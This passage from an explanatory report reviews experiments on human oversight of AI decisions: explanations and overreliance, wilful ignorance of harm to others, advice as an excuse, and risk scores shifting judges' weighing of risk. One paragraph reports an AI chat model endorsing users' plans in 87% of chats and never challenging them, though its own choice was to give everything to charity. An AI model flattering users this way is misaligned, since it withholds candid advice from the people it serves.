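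On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People working with the AI were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% with the AI's key words highlighted. People with the AI also did better than either alone on the other two tasks, but explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task compared with showing only the AI's confidence. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and, for beer reviews and logic questions, to lower it when the AI was wrong.

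One book review in the experiment shows how this can happen. The AI wrongly classed it as positive and highlighted its most favourable sentence. The end of the review was negative, but a reader who stopped at the highlighted sentence would agree with the AI. Bansal and colleagues tried also highlighting the strongest sentence for the opposite answer when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports the same trade-off from other research, where explanations that contrast the possible answers reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

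On the logic questions, the best of these explanations were arguments written by an expert for one or both of the leading answers. Of the people who saw them, 63% found the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

Fluent prose may persuade people even more. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions but hardly changed overall accuracy. Much of the added reliance was on predictions that were wrong.

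### Showing doctors that a model is looking at the wrong thing

In principle, an explanation should be most useful when it can reveal a specific flaw in the model. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who judged whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI's predictions. For example, one model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that influenced the prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients.

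Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The table shows how their accuracy changed with it, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased model, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

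To catch the bias, a clinician had to notice that the map highlighted bone instead of lung, infer that the model was using age as a shortcut, and disregard its prediction. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. Someone who had not thought about how a model can go wrong might take a bright patch on an X-ray as a sign that the model had found an abnormality.

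Studies in which the AI is mostly right can't show whether explanations help people catch a wrong forecast. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw explanations. The gain from adding explanations was not significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit, but the researchers tested only correct advice, so explanations that persuaded more people to follow it would have improved accuracy even if they didn't help anyone judge the advice.

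### Does transparency make people trust a system too much?

Explanations may also make a system seem competent to reviewers who never use them to check anything. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000, before and after seeing an AI's answer. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the answer. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time, no better than chance. Participants never learned how well they or the AI had done.

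On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong answer 1.0 times, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right answer 0.6 times. Those who found the AI more transparent made more switches of both kinds. They also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more switches to wrong answers. Among people who trusted the AI and held it responsible to a similar degree, those who found it more transparent switched to wrong answers less often. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people evaluate advice but also makes them feel less need to do so.

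However, they randomised only the explanations, not how transparent people found the AI. Someone who generally likes computers might call the AI transparent, trust it and follow it, whatever it showed them. Seeing an explanation was only weakly correlated with switching to wrong answers (0.105) and to right ones (0.039), and with 200 people either correlation could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore evidence that people who feel they understand a system follow it more, but weaker evidence that explanations cause them to.

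*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) randomised whether people saw what an AI had concluded from each of its sources, which is closer to showing its reasoning. The AI valued used cars from photographs and written specifications, and some of the 240 participants saw both conclusions. They followed the AI more when the two conclusions agreed, but when the conclusions disagreed, they behaved as if they hadn't seen the conflict. The researchers had set the AI to be right 75% of the time in both situations, so agreement was no reason for extra trust. Participants couldn't have known this, and in ordinary life two sources that agree usually do deserve more trust, but the same reasoning should have made participants more cautious when the sources disagreed. Written explanations made decisions more accurate in this experiment, again by getting people to follow an AI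 that was usually right.

In sales forecasting, following the system more can be an improvement, because planners make so many unnecessary changes. For *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, Leif Feddersen had 230 people review two-week forecasts for food products at Walmart. One group saw only past sales and the forecast. A second group also saw how the model had calculated each forecast. For Memorial Day 2016, for example, it started from a general level of 72 units, subtracted 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 because it was a Monday, and added 43.1 for the holiday, which gives about 70. A third group could also change these components.

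| | Forecast only | Components shown | Components adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts changed | 86% | 78% | 62% |
| Error relative to the original forecast | +7% | +5% | +8% |
| Satisfaction (higher is better) | 5.13 | 4.74 | 4.31 |

People who saw the components made fewer and smaller changes, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. Those who could adjust the components left more forecasts alone, but some of their changes were very large and harmful. They also reported understanding the model less than people who had received no explanation of it, probably because they had discovered how much there was to understand.

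Feddersen calls the set-up a worst case. Participants earned a bonus for improving forecasts but had no information that the model lacked, so they had little to add. Even so, they improved the forecast for one product, where the graph of past sales made it obvious that the model's figures were too low. A planner who knew about a coming promotion might benefit more from the components, by using them to check whether the model had already allowed for it.

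### Explanations that are quick to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that many explanations fail because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. For example, if someone must read a whole review to judge the highlighted words, the highlighting saves them little effort. In five studies with 731 people, they used mazes so that they could vary the effort of both checking the explanation and solving the maze. A simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one of four possible exits and highlighted a path to it as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

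In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not clearly reduce how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people accepted fewer wrong exits with the path and made more accurate decisions overall. Solving a maze that large takes a long time, but checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is much quicker. Writing the same path out as "left, up, right" was no better than giving no explanation, since people had to trace every step themselves. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit.

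People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. Someone who always follows an AI that is right 80% of the time loses the bonus on one maze in five, so a perfect check is worth an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the check would be worth only half a cent even at the higher rate. Reviewers have less reason to check each case as a system improves, so checking has to become easier if they are to keep doing it.

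Mazes are an unusually favourable case, because a path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. Highlighted words don't prove that a review is positive, and a heatmap over the lungs doesn't prove that a patient has pneumonia. Nobody can check a forecast of tomorrow's flood this way either, but an officer can check the data that went into it. A panel showing the model's reading for each gauge next to the latest inspection report would make a broken gauge much easier to spot than a paragraph about river conditions would.

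### Can people learn which explanations to distrust?

Reviewers might also get better with practice if they found out when the system had been wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis to see whether participants had any chance to learn, and finds that most did not. A typical participant made 30 decisions in one session, with no practice. Only 10 of the papers included outcome feedback, where people are told the right answer after they decide.

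Berger and colleagues then compared synergy with and without feedback, in conditions where the AI explained itself:

| | Results | Average synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback made little difference without explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. Someone who sees twenty heatmaps and learns each time whether the diagnosis was right could notice that the diagnosis tends to be wrong when the map highlights bone.

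The estimate with feedback is uncertain because its interval includes zero and its 24 results come from only four papers. More importantly, no researcher in the 74 papers randomly gave feedback to some participants and not others. The papers with feedback may differ from the rest in their tasks, participants, pay or AI accuracy, and any of these could have produced the higher synergy. Berger and colleagues checked the other characteristics in the original meta-analysis one at a time, and feedback was still associated with higher synergy, but unrecorded differences or several differences occurring together could still explain the result.

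Bansal's experiment, one of the four, shows the difficulty. Participants learned the right answer after every question, and together with the AI they did better than people alone and the AI alone. But Bansal and colleagues had also matched the AI's accuracy to people's, which makes synergy easier to achieve, and on the review tasks they paid a bonus that nobody could earn just by copying the AI. The experiment counts as a case of explanations, feedback and positive synergy, although its own randomised comparison found that people with AI did equally well without explanations.

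To find out whether feedback makes explanations useful, researchers would have to randomly assign people to get explanations, feedback, both or neither. Everyone would judge the same cases, use the same AI and get the same pay. If Berger and colleagues are right, feedback should help more when people also get explanations. The researchers would need to report results for right and wrong advice separately, because people can also learn from feedback that the AI is better than they are and defer to it. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had decision-by-decision data, people learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. A final round of new cases without feedback would show whether people had learned to recognise mistakes.

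Even if that experiment succeeded, many reviewers would find it hard to get useful feedback at work. A demand planner sees actual sales within weeks, but a flood officer may see a serious flood only once a decade, and one dry night after a 20% forecast is almost no evidence that the forecast was wrong. The officer could practise on past forecasts instead, including some the model got badly wrong.

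## Do people avoid information about harm to others?

Practising on past forecasts would help only an officer who wants to know where the system goes wrong. Human review also assumes that reviewers want to know whom a decision would hurt. In experiments, many people choose not to find out how their decisions affect others, even when finding out is free. Researchers call this wilful ignorance.

### A free look at the other person's payment

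Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, asked students to choose between two options that also set the payment of another participant. Option A always paid the chooser $6 and option B always paid $5. The other person's payment depended on which of two situations applied:

| | Interests conflict | Interests align |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for the chooser, $1 for the other | $6 for the chooser, $5 for the other |
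| Option B | $5 for the chooser, $5 for the other | $5 for the chooser, $1 for the other |

According to *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, 74% of the students who knew that their interests conflicted with the other person's chose B, giving up $1 so that the other person would get $4 more. Another group knew only that their interests were equally likely to conflict or not, but they could click a button to find out. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, report that 44% never clicked. Among students whose interests did conflict, all those who hadn't clicked chose A.

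Someone who hasn't clicked can easily defend choosing A. Without the information, both options are equally likely to pay the other person $1 or $5, so giving up a dollar to choose B wouldn't raise the other person's average payment of $3. The harm comes mostly from the decision not to click, because someone who clicks can always pick the option that pays the other person $5. Doing so raises the other person's average payment by $2 and costs the chooser 50 cents on average.

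Dana and colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the findings in a double-blind experiment, where participants had less reason to worry about what the researchers thought of them.

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in variations of this experiment. On average, 40% avoided information they could easily have had. People were 15.6 percentage points less likely to be generous when they could stay ignorant than when they received the information automatically. But Grossman and Hua found avoidance rates from 16% to 73% in 14 articles that used the original game, so an organisation can't assume that 40% of its own staff would avoid information.

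### Why people don't look

One explanation is that people are protecting their self-image. Someone who wants the extra dollar but also wants to feel fair can have both by not clicking. In support of this, Grossman and Hua report that people readily look when ignorance would no longer excuse a selfish choice. If people had just overlooked the button, it should make no difference whether ignorance was an excuse.

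But inattention probably explains some of the avoidance. *Strategic Ignorance in the Presence of Bystanders* (Grossman, Hua and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of people who stayed ignorant fell by more than half when the choice to look had its own screen. The research plan, *Strategic Ignorance with Third-Party Information Provision* (2023), reports that an earlier attempt by the same team, which also used a separate screen, found no statistically significant fall in generosity among 116 pairs. The team then moved both choices onto one screen and avoided drawing attention to the option to look. A separate screen makes the option harder to miss, but it may also make ignorance a worse excuse, because the person has to decline the information openly.

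In the same experiment, a third participant could reveal the situation to people who had not asked to know. Most of those who were told changed their choice to benefit the other person, even at a cost to themselves. They were therefore not simply selfish, but may have either avoided the information or overlooked it. Some may also have behaved better because somebody was watching.

More generous people are also more likely to look at the information. Medical Xpress (2023) reports from the meta-analysis that people who chose to learn the consequences were 7 percentage points more likely to be generous than people who received the information automatically. This can mislead an organisation that compares reviewers who open a panel with those who don't. If the reviewers who open it make kinder decisions, they may have been kinder to begin with, and the panel may have had no effect.

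In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) tested whether people using an AI system behave similarly. Participants acted as loan officers and decided which of two unemployed borrowers should get a real $10,000 loan. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see how it had reached them. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more interested in the scores than those whose bonus did not, but less interested in the explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised borrowers for their race or gender. In one version of the experiment, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. The gap almost disappeared when the explanations contained no demographic information.

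Financial self-interest therefore seems to explain the 10-point gap, but it can't explain why more than half of all participants skipped the explanations. Many people may not see how an explanation would help. In a second experiment, the AI had rated a loan as high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants then learned that the borrower had spent that time earning a professional certificate. This made an explanation more valuable, because it would show whether the AI had misread the time out of work. Yet participants offered 25.6% less for it. Only when Chan guided them through the reasoning did their offers rise, by 23.7%.

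A flood officer on a fixed salary has no bonus to lose, so the financial motive to avoid information about harm would be weaker. But the officer may still skip a breakdown of who would be flooded because reading it takes time or doesn't seem useful.

### When people avoid information about their own gain

Momsen, Bachler and colleagues, in *Do people willfully ignore decision support?*, tested wilful ignorance with a computer aid for a difficult planning task. Participants, most of them students, chose which of ten customer orders to fill with a machine that could produce 100 units. Each order had a size, a revenue and a cost for rejecting it. Finding the best combination is a knapsack problem, like packing the most valuable load into a bag of limited size. The aid was free, but participants had to click to see its recommended combination.

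In the first experiment, some participants could look at the aid only after they had made a choice. Of these 218 participants, 185 looked, even though they might have preferred not to learn that they had chosen badly. Those who looked earned an average of €4.65 with their second choice, compared with the whole group's average of €3.09 with its first.

The second experiment added another person, who lost money for every unit by which the total size of the selected orders missed 100. There were now two aids. The "own" aid recommended orders that paid the participant €5.60 and the other person €0.40, while the "other" aid recommended orders that paid each of them €3.20. One group saw both aids, and the other two groups each saw one and could click to reveal the second. The table shows average payments.

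| Display | Participants | Own payment | Other person's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both aids visible | 152 | €3.25 | €1.04 |
| "Other" aid hidden, participant looked | 76 | €3.98 | €1.28 |
| "Other" aid hidden, participant didn't look | 74 | €2.83 | €1.19 |
| "Own" aid hidden, participant looked | 75 | €4.19 | €0.99 |
| "Own" aid hidden, participant didn't look | 44 | €2.31 | €1.94 |

About half of the participants left the "other" aid closed when it was hidden. Hiding it did not significantly raise participants' own payments compared with showing both aids, so there is no sign that they used ignorance to be more selfish. Hiding the "own" aid raised the other person's average payment to about €1.34, counting both participants who opened the aid and those who didn't, compared with €1.04 when both aids were visible.

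Momsen and colleagues suggest that some people avoided the "own" aid because they wanted to be generous and didn't want to be tempted to be selfish. But some of those who left it closed may just have followed the only recommendation on the screen.

In this experiment, the other person did worst, on average, when participants saw everything. This suggests that avoiding information about harm to others is not the only problem, and that showing people everything is not an obvious remedy. At a flood desk, for example, a prominent figure for what the town would save by not evacuating could draw attention away from the tenants who would be flooded.

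The experiment differs from Dana's in two ways that may explain the result. All participants learned from the instructions how the other person was paid, and they could see the total size of the selected orders on the screen, so they could work out the harm without opening the aid. Generosity was also more expensive. Following the "other" aid instead of the "own" aid cost €2.40 and gave the other person €2.80, whereas Dana's students could give $4 by giving up $1. People who act selfishly even when they know the harm don't need ignorance as an excuse. Grossman and Hua describe ignorance for generous reasons as rare, and say that it often vanishes after subtle changes in framing or incentives.

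### Responsibility when the system narrows the choice

People who see the harm may still feel that the decision isn't really theirs. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to watch videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, they had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the actions it considered unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one, depending on the group. In the first nine emergencies, it left the correct action available. In the last, every action led to a crash.

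Participants with only one available action felt less morally responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between participants with two actions and those with six. Only the group with one action was more accurate than the others, so in this experiment the restriction improved safety only when it left people with no real choice.

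People who could only approve or reject a single action may have been right to feel less responsible. The people with six actions could not have prevented the final crash either, but they had no way of knowing that. Skitka's correlations suggested that people who feel less responsible check less carefully, but this study did not test that. Still, an officer who sees only "No evacuation" and an approve button is in much the same position as the group with one action. Faas and colleagues warn against solving this with pseudo-choices, such as adding an obviously unsuitable option just to give the reviewer something to reject.

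### Advice as an excuse

A recommendation can also make selfish behaviour easier to justify. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) had 1,817 people roll a die in private and paid them 50 pence for each point they reported. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports would average 3.5. Before rolling, most participants read advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. Some of the advice came from people and some from GPT-J, an early language model.

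| Advice | Average report, AI advice | Average report, human advice |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged honesty | 4.01 | 3.93 |
| Encouraged dishonesty | 4.60 | 4.59 |

People who read no advice reported an average of 3.99, so they were already lying somewhat. Dishonest advice made people lie more, but honest advice made no significant difference. The participants in the table didn't know whether a person or an AI had written their advice, and telling other participants the source did not change the results. Everyone already knew that honesty was right, so they learned nothing new from advice to be honest, while advice to lie gave them a justification. Participants who read dishonest advice did rate lying as more justifiable, but they answered after reporting their roll, so they may have been excusing what they had just done.

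Longer conversations with a much better model don't necessarily make people more generous. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Average donations were £25.80 after a chat with ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 after a chat with another participant and £30.40 with no advice, but the differences were not significant. People rated the AI as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

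When the researchers asked the model for its own decision, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But in chats where it suggested an amount, the average was about £37, almost the same as for human advisers. It endorsed the person's plans in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged them. An organisation that wants an AI assistant to speak up for the people a decision affects should therefore test it in real conversations with reviewers.

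Advice also changes how much other people blame the decision-maker. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, let 633 people spend up to 20 of their own points to punish someone who had kept money instead of sharing it with a charity. Participants spent an average of 5.41 points if that person had received no advice, 4.34 if the advice had been selfish and 6.12 if it had been generous. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no difference. A reviewer who expects this has a reason to prefer seeing only a recommendation to seeing the harm, because ignoring a clear warning about other people looks worse than following bad advice.

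### Showing harm without a click

A button marked "show affected households" lets a reviewer avoid the information, overlook it or decide that it isn't worth the time. Showing the households by default partly addresses all three problems, and the reviewer can't later claim that the information was never on the screen. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which ignorance fell sharply when people had to choose actively whether to look, and fell further when the information appeared unless they declined it. If there is too much to show at once, making reviewers choose on a separate screen whether to see it may be a reasonable compromise. It may also help to ask reviewers what they are trying to achieve before they see the case. Bopp and Schnedler, in *Does room for reflection reduce ignorance and increase pro-social behavior?*, found that people who described their aims were more likely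 to inform themselves.

Information that is always on the screen may lose its effect. *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior* studied meat from intensive farming in a laboratory and in university canteens. People who preferred to avoid evidence about farming practices responded particularly strongly when they saw it, but their response disappeared within two weeks. New figures for each storm may help keep a flood officer's attention, but a caseworker who sees similar text in every file could soon stop reading it.

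The wording may matter too. Vu suggests leaving out strong moral emphasis, because it threatens people's self-image and gives them more reason to avoid the information. Researchers have not yet tested this systematically. On the flood panel, "140 uninsured households in the flood zone" would probably work better than asking the officer to think of the victims. The officer could also use the number to check whether there are enough buses.

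## Does a risk score change how people weigh risk against other values?

Seeing the number of uninsured households on a flood panel can correct an officer's estimate of how many people a flood would hurt. It can also lead the officer to give flooding more weight relative to things the panel leaves out, such as the wages people lose when they evacuate.

A risk score could affect a judge in the same two ways. After an arrest in the United States, a court decides whether to hold the defendant in jail until trial. Some courts use a risk score, an automated forecast of how likely the defendant is to miss the trial or be rearrested if released. The judge has to balance that risk against the defendant's liberty and the harm jail does to their job and family, which the score does not measure.

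If a judge starts detaining more people after the court introduces a risk score, the score may have corrected the judge's underestimate of the risk, as intended. But the judge may instead estimate the risk as before and give it more weight, which would be a policy change that no legislature or court had chosen. Comparing decisions with and without the score can't show which of these happened.

### How to separate estimating from weighing

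*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) describes an online experiment with 2,140 lay people, designed to tell the two effects apart. About half considered defendants awaiting trial. The others considered applications for government home-improvement loans, which are for people on low incomes who can't get affordable credit from a bank. The loan group had to balance the risk of default against aims such as equity and economic development.

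In both settings, Green and Chen randomly chose who saw a risk score. The score was a percentage, such as 40%, and came with no recommendation. A quarter of the participants estimated each person's risk, and the rest decided whether to detain the defendant or reject the loan. Nobody did both, because asking people to estimate risk might itself make them care more about it.

For each defendant or applicant, Green and Chen averaged the estimates of about 18 people who had seen the same display as the people deciding. They used this average as the deciders' "perceived risk", r, and modelled the probability p of detention or rejection as

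ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × r

Here a is how harsh people are when they see no risk, and b measures how steeply their harshness rises with the risk they see. If the score only improved people's estimates, a and b would stay the same. People would be just as likely to detain a defendant they saw as a 30% risk whether or not they had seen a score.

Both curves changed. For defendants, a fell from −2.74 to −3.88 and b rose from 0.60 to 0.87 (with r measured in steps of ten percentage points). For loans, a rose from −4.15 to −3.41 and b barely changed. The table shows the effect of these changes at three levels of perceived risk.

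| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, with score | Loan rejected, no score | Loan rejected, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |

People who saw a score were more lenient towards low-risk defendants and harsher towards high-risk ones. In loan decisions, people who saw a score were harsher at every level of risk.

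### When a better estimate changes nothing

The scores improved people's estimates. On a scale where 1 is perfect, average accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.75 for defendants and from 0.75 to 0.83 for loans. People had greatly overestimated the risk of default, and the score brought their average estimate down from 38.5% to 24.3%. Yet they rejected about as many loans as before, 23.1% compared with 22.1%.

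Green and Chen's curves show how this can happen. For example, people might put a defendant's risk at 60% without a score and 55% with one, while their estimate for a loan applicant falls from 40% to 25%.

| | No score | Better estimate, old weighing | Better estimate, new weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detention | 70% | 64% | 71% |
| Chance of loan rejection | 15% | 7% | 14% |

The better estimate should have helped both people. But the score also changed how decision-makers weighed risk against other values, so the defendant ended up slightly worse off than with no score, and the loan applicant only slightly better off. The score would have looked like a success in an evaluation that measured only the accuracy of the estimates.

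Green and Chen simulated decisions about more than 4,000 people in each setting. They compared the score's full effect with a hypothetical case in which it changed only people's estimates of risk. The change in how people weighed risk widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points and raised the share of rejected loans from 14.9% to 23.2%. The paper's summary reports these changes as a "1.9%" increase in racial disparity and an "8.3%" cut in government aid, but both figures are percentage points. In relative terms, the racial gap grew by about a third and rejections by more than half.

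Introducing the score reduced loan approvals by only 1.0 point compared with having no score, not by the full 8.3 points. The other 7.3 points are a benefit that applicants should have received from the better estimates but didn't.

Whether the change in how people weighed risk did harm depends partly on the standard used to judge it. Detention fell by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 for Black defendants, so the gap between them widened. Someone who mainly wants fewer people in jail might still welcome the change. The loans result is harder to defend, since people turned down more applicants who would have repaid.

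Participants who saw a score gave risk more weight than those who didn't, but they didn't seem to notice the change. They actually expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. An organisation that asked its reviewers about their priorities would probably miss the change too.

### Could something else explain the change?

Green and Chen considered whether the score had only made people more confident in their risk estimates. Someone who is certain that a defendant's risk is low may be more willing to release them, which would make decisions depend more strongly on perceived risk without any change in values. They argue that this can't explain the loan results, where rejections rose even for applicants with almost no perceived risk. People who saw a score also reported no more confidence than people who didn't.

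The steeper response to defendants could also come from averaging across people. Suppose everyone detains a defendant whose risk they put above 50%. If their estimates average 60% but range from 30% to 90%, many will release the defendant. If seeing the same score moves their estimates closer to 60%, nearly all will detain. The average curve gets steeper even though nobody has changed how they weigh risk. This explanation fails for loans, because most perceived risks there were well below 50%, so less scatter would have led to fewer rejections.

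With loans, the problem may be that the two groups had different incentives. Green and Chen paid the people who estimated risk a bonus for accuracy but paid the people who made decisions a flat fee, so the deciders may have taken less notice of the score and gone on overestimating the risk. Green and Chen find this implausible because almost half of the applicants whose estimated risk fell were rejected more often with the score, so the score would have had to push the two groups in opposite directions. But if the deciders had ignored the score completely, chance alone would have produced a roughly even split. Rejections tended to fall more where estimates fell more, so the deciders did not ignore the score completely, but some of the 8.3 points could still be due to their taking less notice of it.

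Each of these alternatives fits the results in only one setting, but a change in how people weigh risk fits both. Green and Chen don't know why the change took a different form in each. They suggest that people already think about risk when they deal with defendants, so the score amplified an existing concern, while with loans it introduced a new one.

### Uneven responses to the same score

A score can also affect people's risk estimates unevenly. In an earlier experiment, *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) asked 554 people to estimate defendants' risk, with or without a score. Nobody had to decide on detention, so the results are about how people estimate risk, not how they weigh it against other values.

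When the score was higher than people's unaided estimate, it moved their estimate 68% of the way towards the score for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. For example, if people would have guessed 30% and the score was 40%, their estimate would rise to 36.8% for a Black defendant and 35.4% for a white one. When the score was lower than their unaided estimate, the defendant's race made almost no difference to how far the score moved them.

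People also departed from the score differently for Black and white defendants. For Black defendants, 30% of their estimates were above the score and 29% were below it. For white defendants, 22% were above and 37% were below. After Green and Chen accounted for age, offence and criminal record, race had no significant association with these departures. Participants seem to have raised their estimates for defendants with many previous arrests or convictions, which the score had already counted, and Black defendants had more of both on average. A demand planner double-counts in the same way when they raise a forecast for a promotion it already includes.

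Later that year, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested whether a different display would help. For defendants, 1,156 people saw either no score or a score in one of five formats:

- the score alone
- the score already filled in as the default answer
- the score shown only after people had made their own estimate
- the score with the factors that had raised or lowered it
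- the score, followed by what the defendant actually did

In all five formats, high scores pulled estimates up more for Black defendants than for white ones, although the difference was statistically significant in only three. Measured as a share of the distance to the score, the difference was smallest when people made their own estimate first, at 7 percentage points, compared with 38 when they saw only the score. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Green and Chen measured the pull from each person's own first estimate in the first case and from other people's average in the second. But the racial difference in departures from the score, which they measured the same way throughout, was also smaller when people estimated first, at 0.6 points compared with 2.3. People who made their own estimate first were the most accurate.

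Explanations did not improve accuracy, and feedback lowered it. After seeing the first outcome, many people started to answer 0% or 100%, because each defendant either had or hadn't broken the terms of release. Feedback on single outcomes can therefore mislead people about how to estimate probabilities. No group received both explanations and feedback, so the experiment doesn't test the combination that Berger and colleagues favour.

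### Judges, poverty and a drug offence

The participants in those experiments were not judges. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan recruited 340 real judges with sentencing experience for *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020). Each judge read one of four versions of a drug case and chose probation, jail or prison. The defendant was either a casual construction worker who had left high school early or a computer technician with a degree, and the file either did or did not include a risk assessment. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the probability that a judge chose jail or prison:

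| | No risk assessment | With risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Relatively affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The same assessment raised the poor defendant's chance of incarceration by about 15 percentage points and lowered the affluent defendant's by about 15. The average rate across the two stayed at about 53%, so a court that checked only its overall incarceration rate would have seen no effect.

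Skeem and her co-authors suggest that poverty can affect sentencing in two opposite ways. It can make a defendant seem less to blame for a past crime, because hardship partly explains it, and it can make a future crime seem more likely. The risk assessment may have turned the judges' attention from blame to risk, which would change how they weighed the two. But the researchers also suggest that stereotypes led judges to read the same score as a higher risk for the poor defendant, which would change their estimate of the risk itself. As Green and Chen point out, the experiment can't separate these explanations, because it compared only decisions.

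The effect may also be smaller in other cases. Skeem and her co-authors chose a case in which either probation or incarceration would be reasonable, so the judges could be influenced more easily. They expect a weaker effect in a real courtroom, where judges see much more material and meet the people involved.

### When leaving out gender makes reviewers less fair

Organisations often try to make a score fair by removing gender or race from the data it uses. If software makes the decision alone, this guarantees that it treats a man and a woman the same if their other data are identical. When a human reviews the score, removing gender may make their treatment less equal, according to *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021).

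Suppose a reviewer wrongly believes that men score 10 points higher than women on a test, when both average 60. A forecast that ignores gender is 60 for everyone. It gives the reviewer the correct overall average but doesn't correct the belief about the difference, so the reviewer expects 65 from a man and 55 from a woman. Separate forecasts of 60 for men and 60 for women would correct that belief. Gillis and colleagues prove more generally that, with enough data, a reviewer who overestimates the difference between two groups will treat them more alike if the forecast uses group membership, unless the reviewer's belief is too fixed for any data to change.

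They then asked 1,241 people to guess how well others had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's gender, age and education, plus an average score for similar people. For some participants, this average included both men and women, and for others it included only people of the test-taker's gender.

Women had done better than men, but participants who saw mixed averages rated men higher overall once Gillis and colleagues weighted the profiles to match the real group of test-takers. With separate averages, the gap was indistinguishable from zero. Among men and women of the same age and education, however, the separate averages widened the gap. Participants with mixed averages rated these men and women about equally, while those with separate averages rated the women higher.

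Gillis and colleagues conclude that participants misunderstood how education and age relate to maths scores for each gender, rather than being openly biased against women with a given profile. The results are preliminary. Participants also only guessed scores, so they had no competing values to weigh. An organisation might have legal or ethical reasons to leave gender out that outweigh a gain in the reviewer's accuracy.

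### Professionals who knew the AI could discriminate

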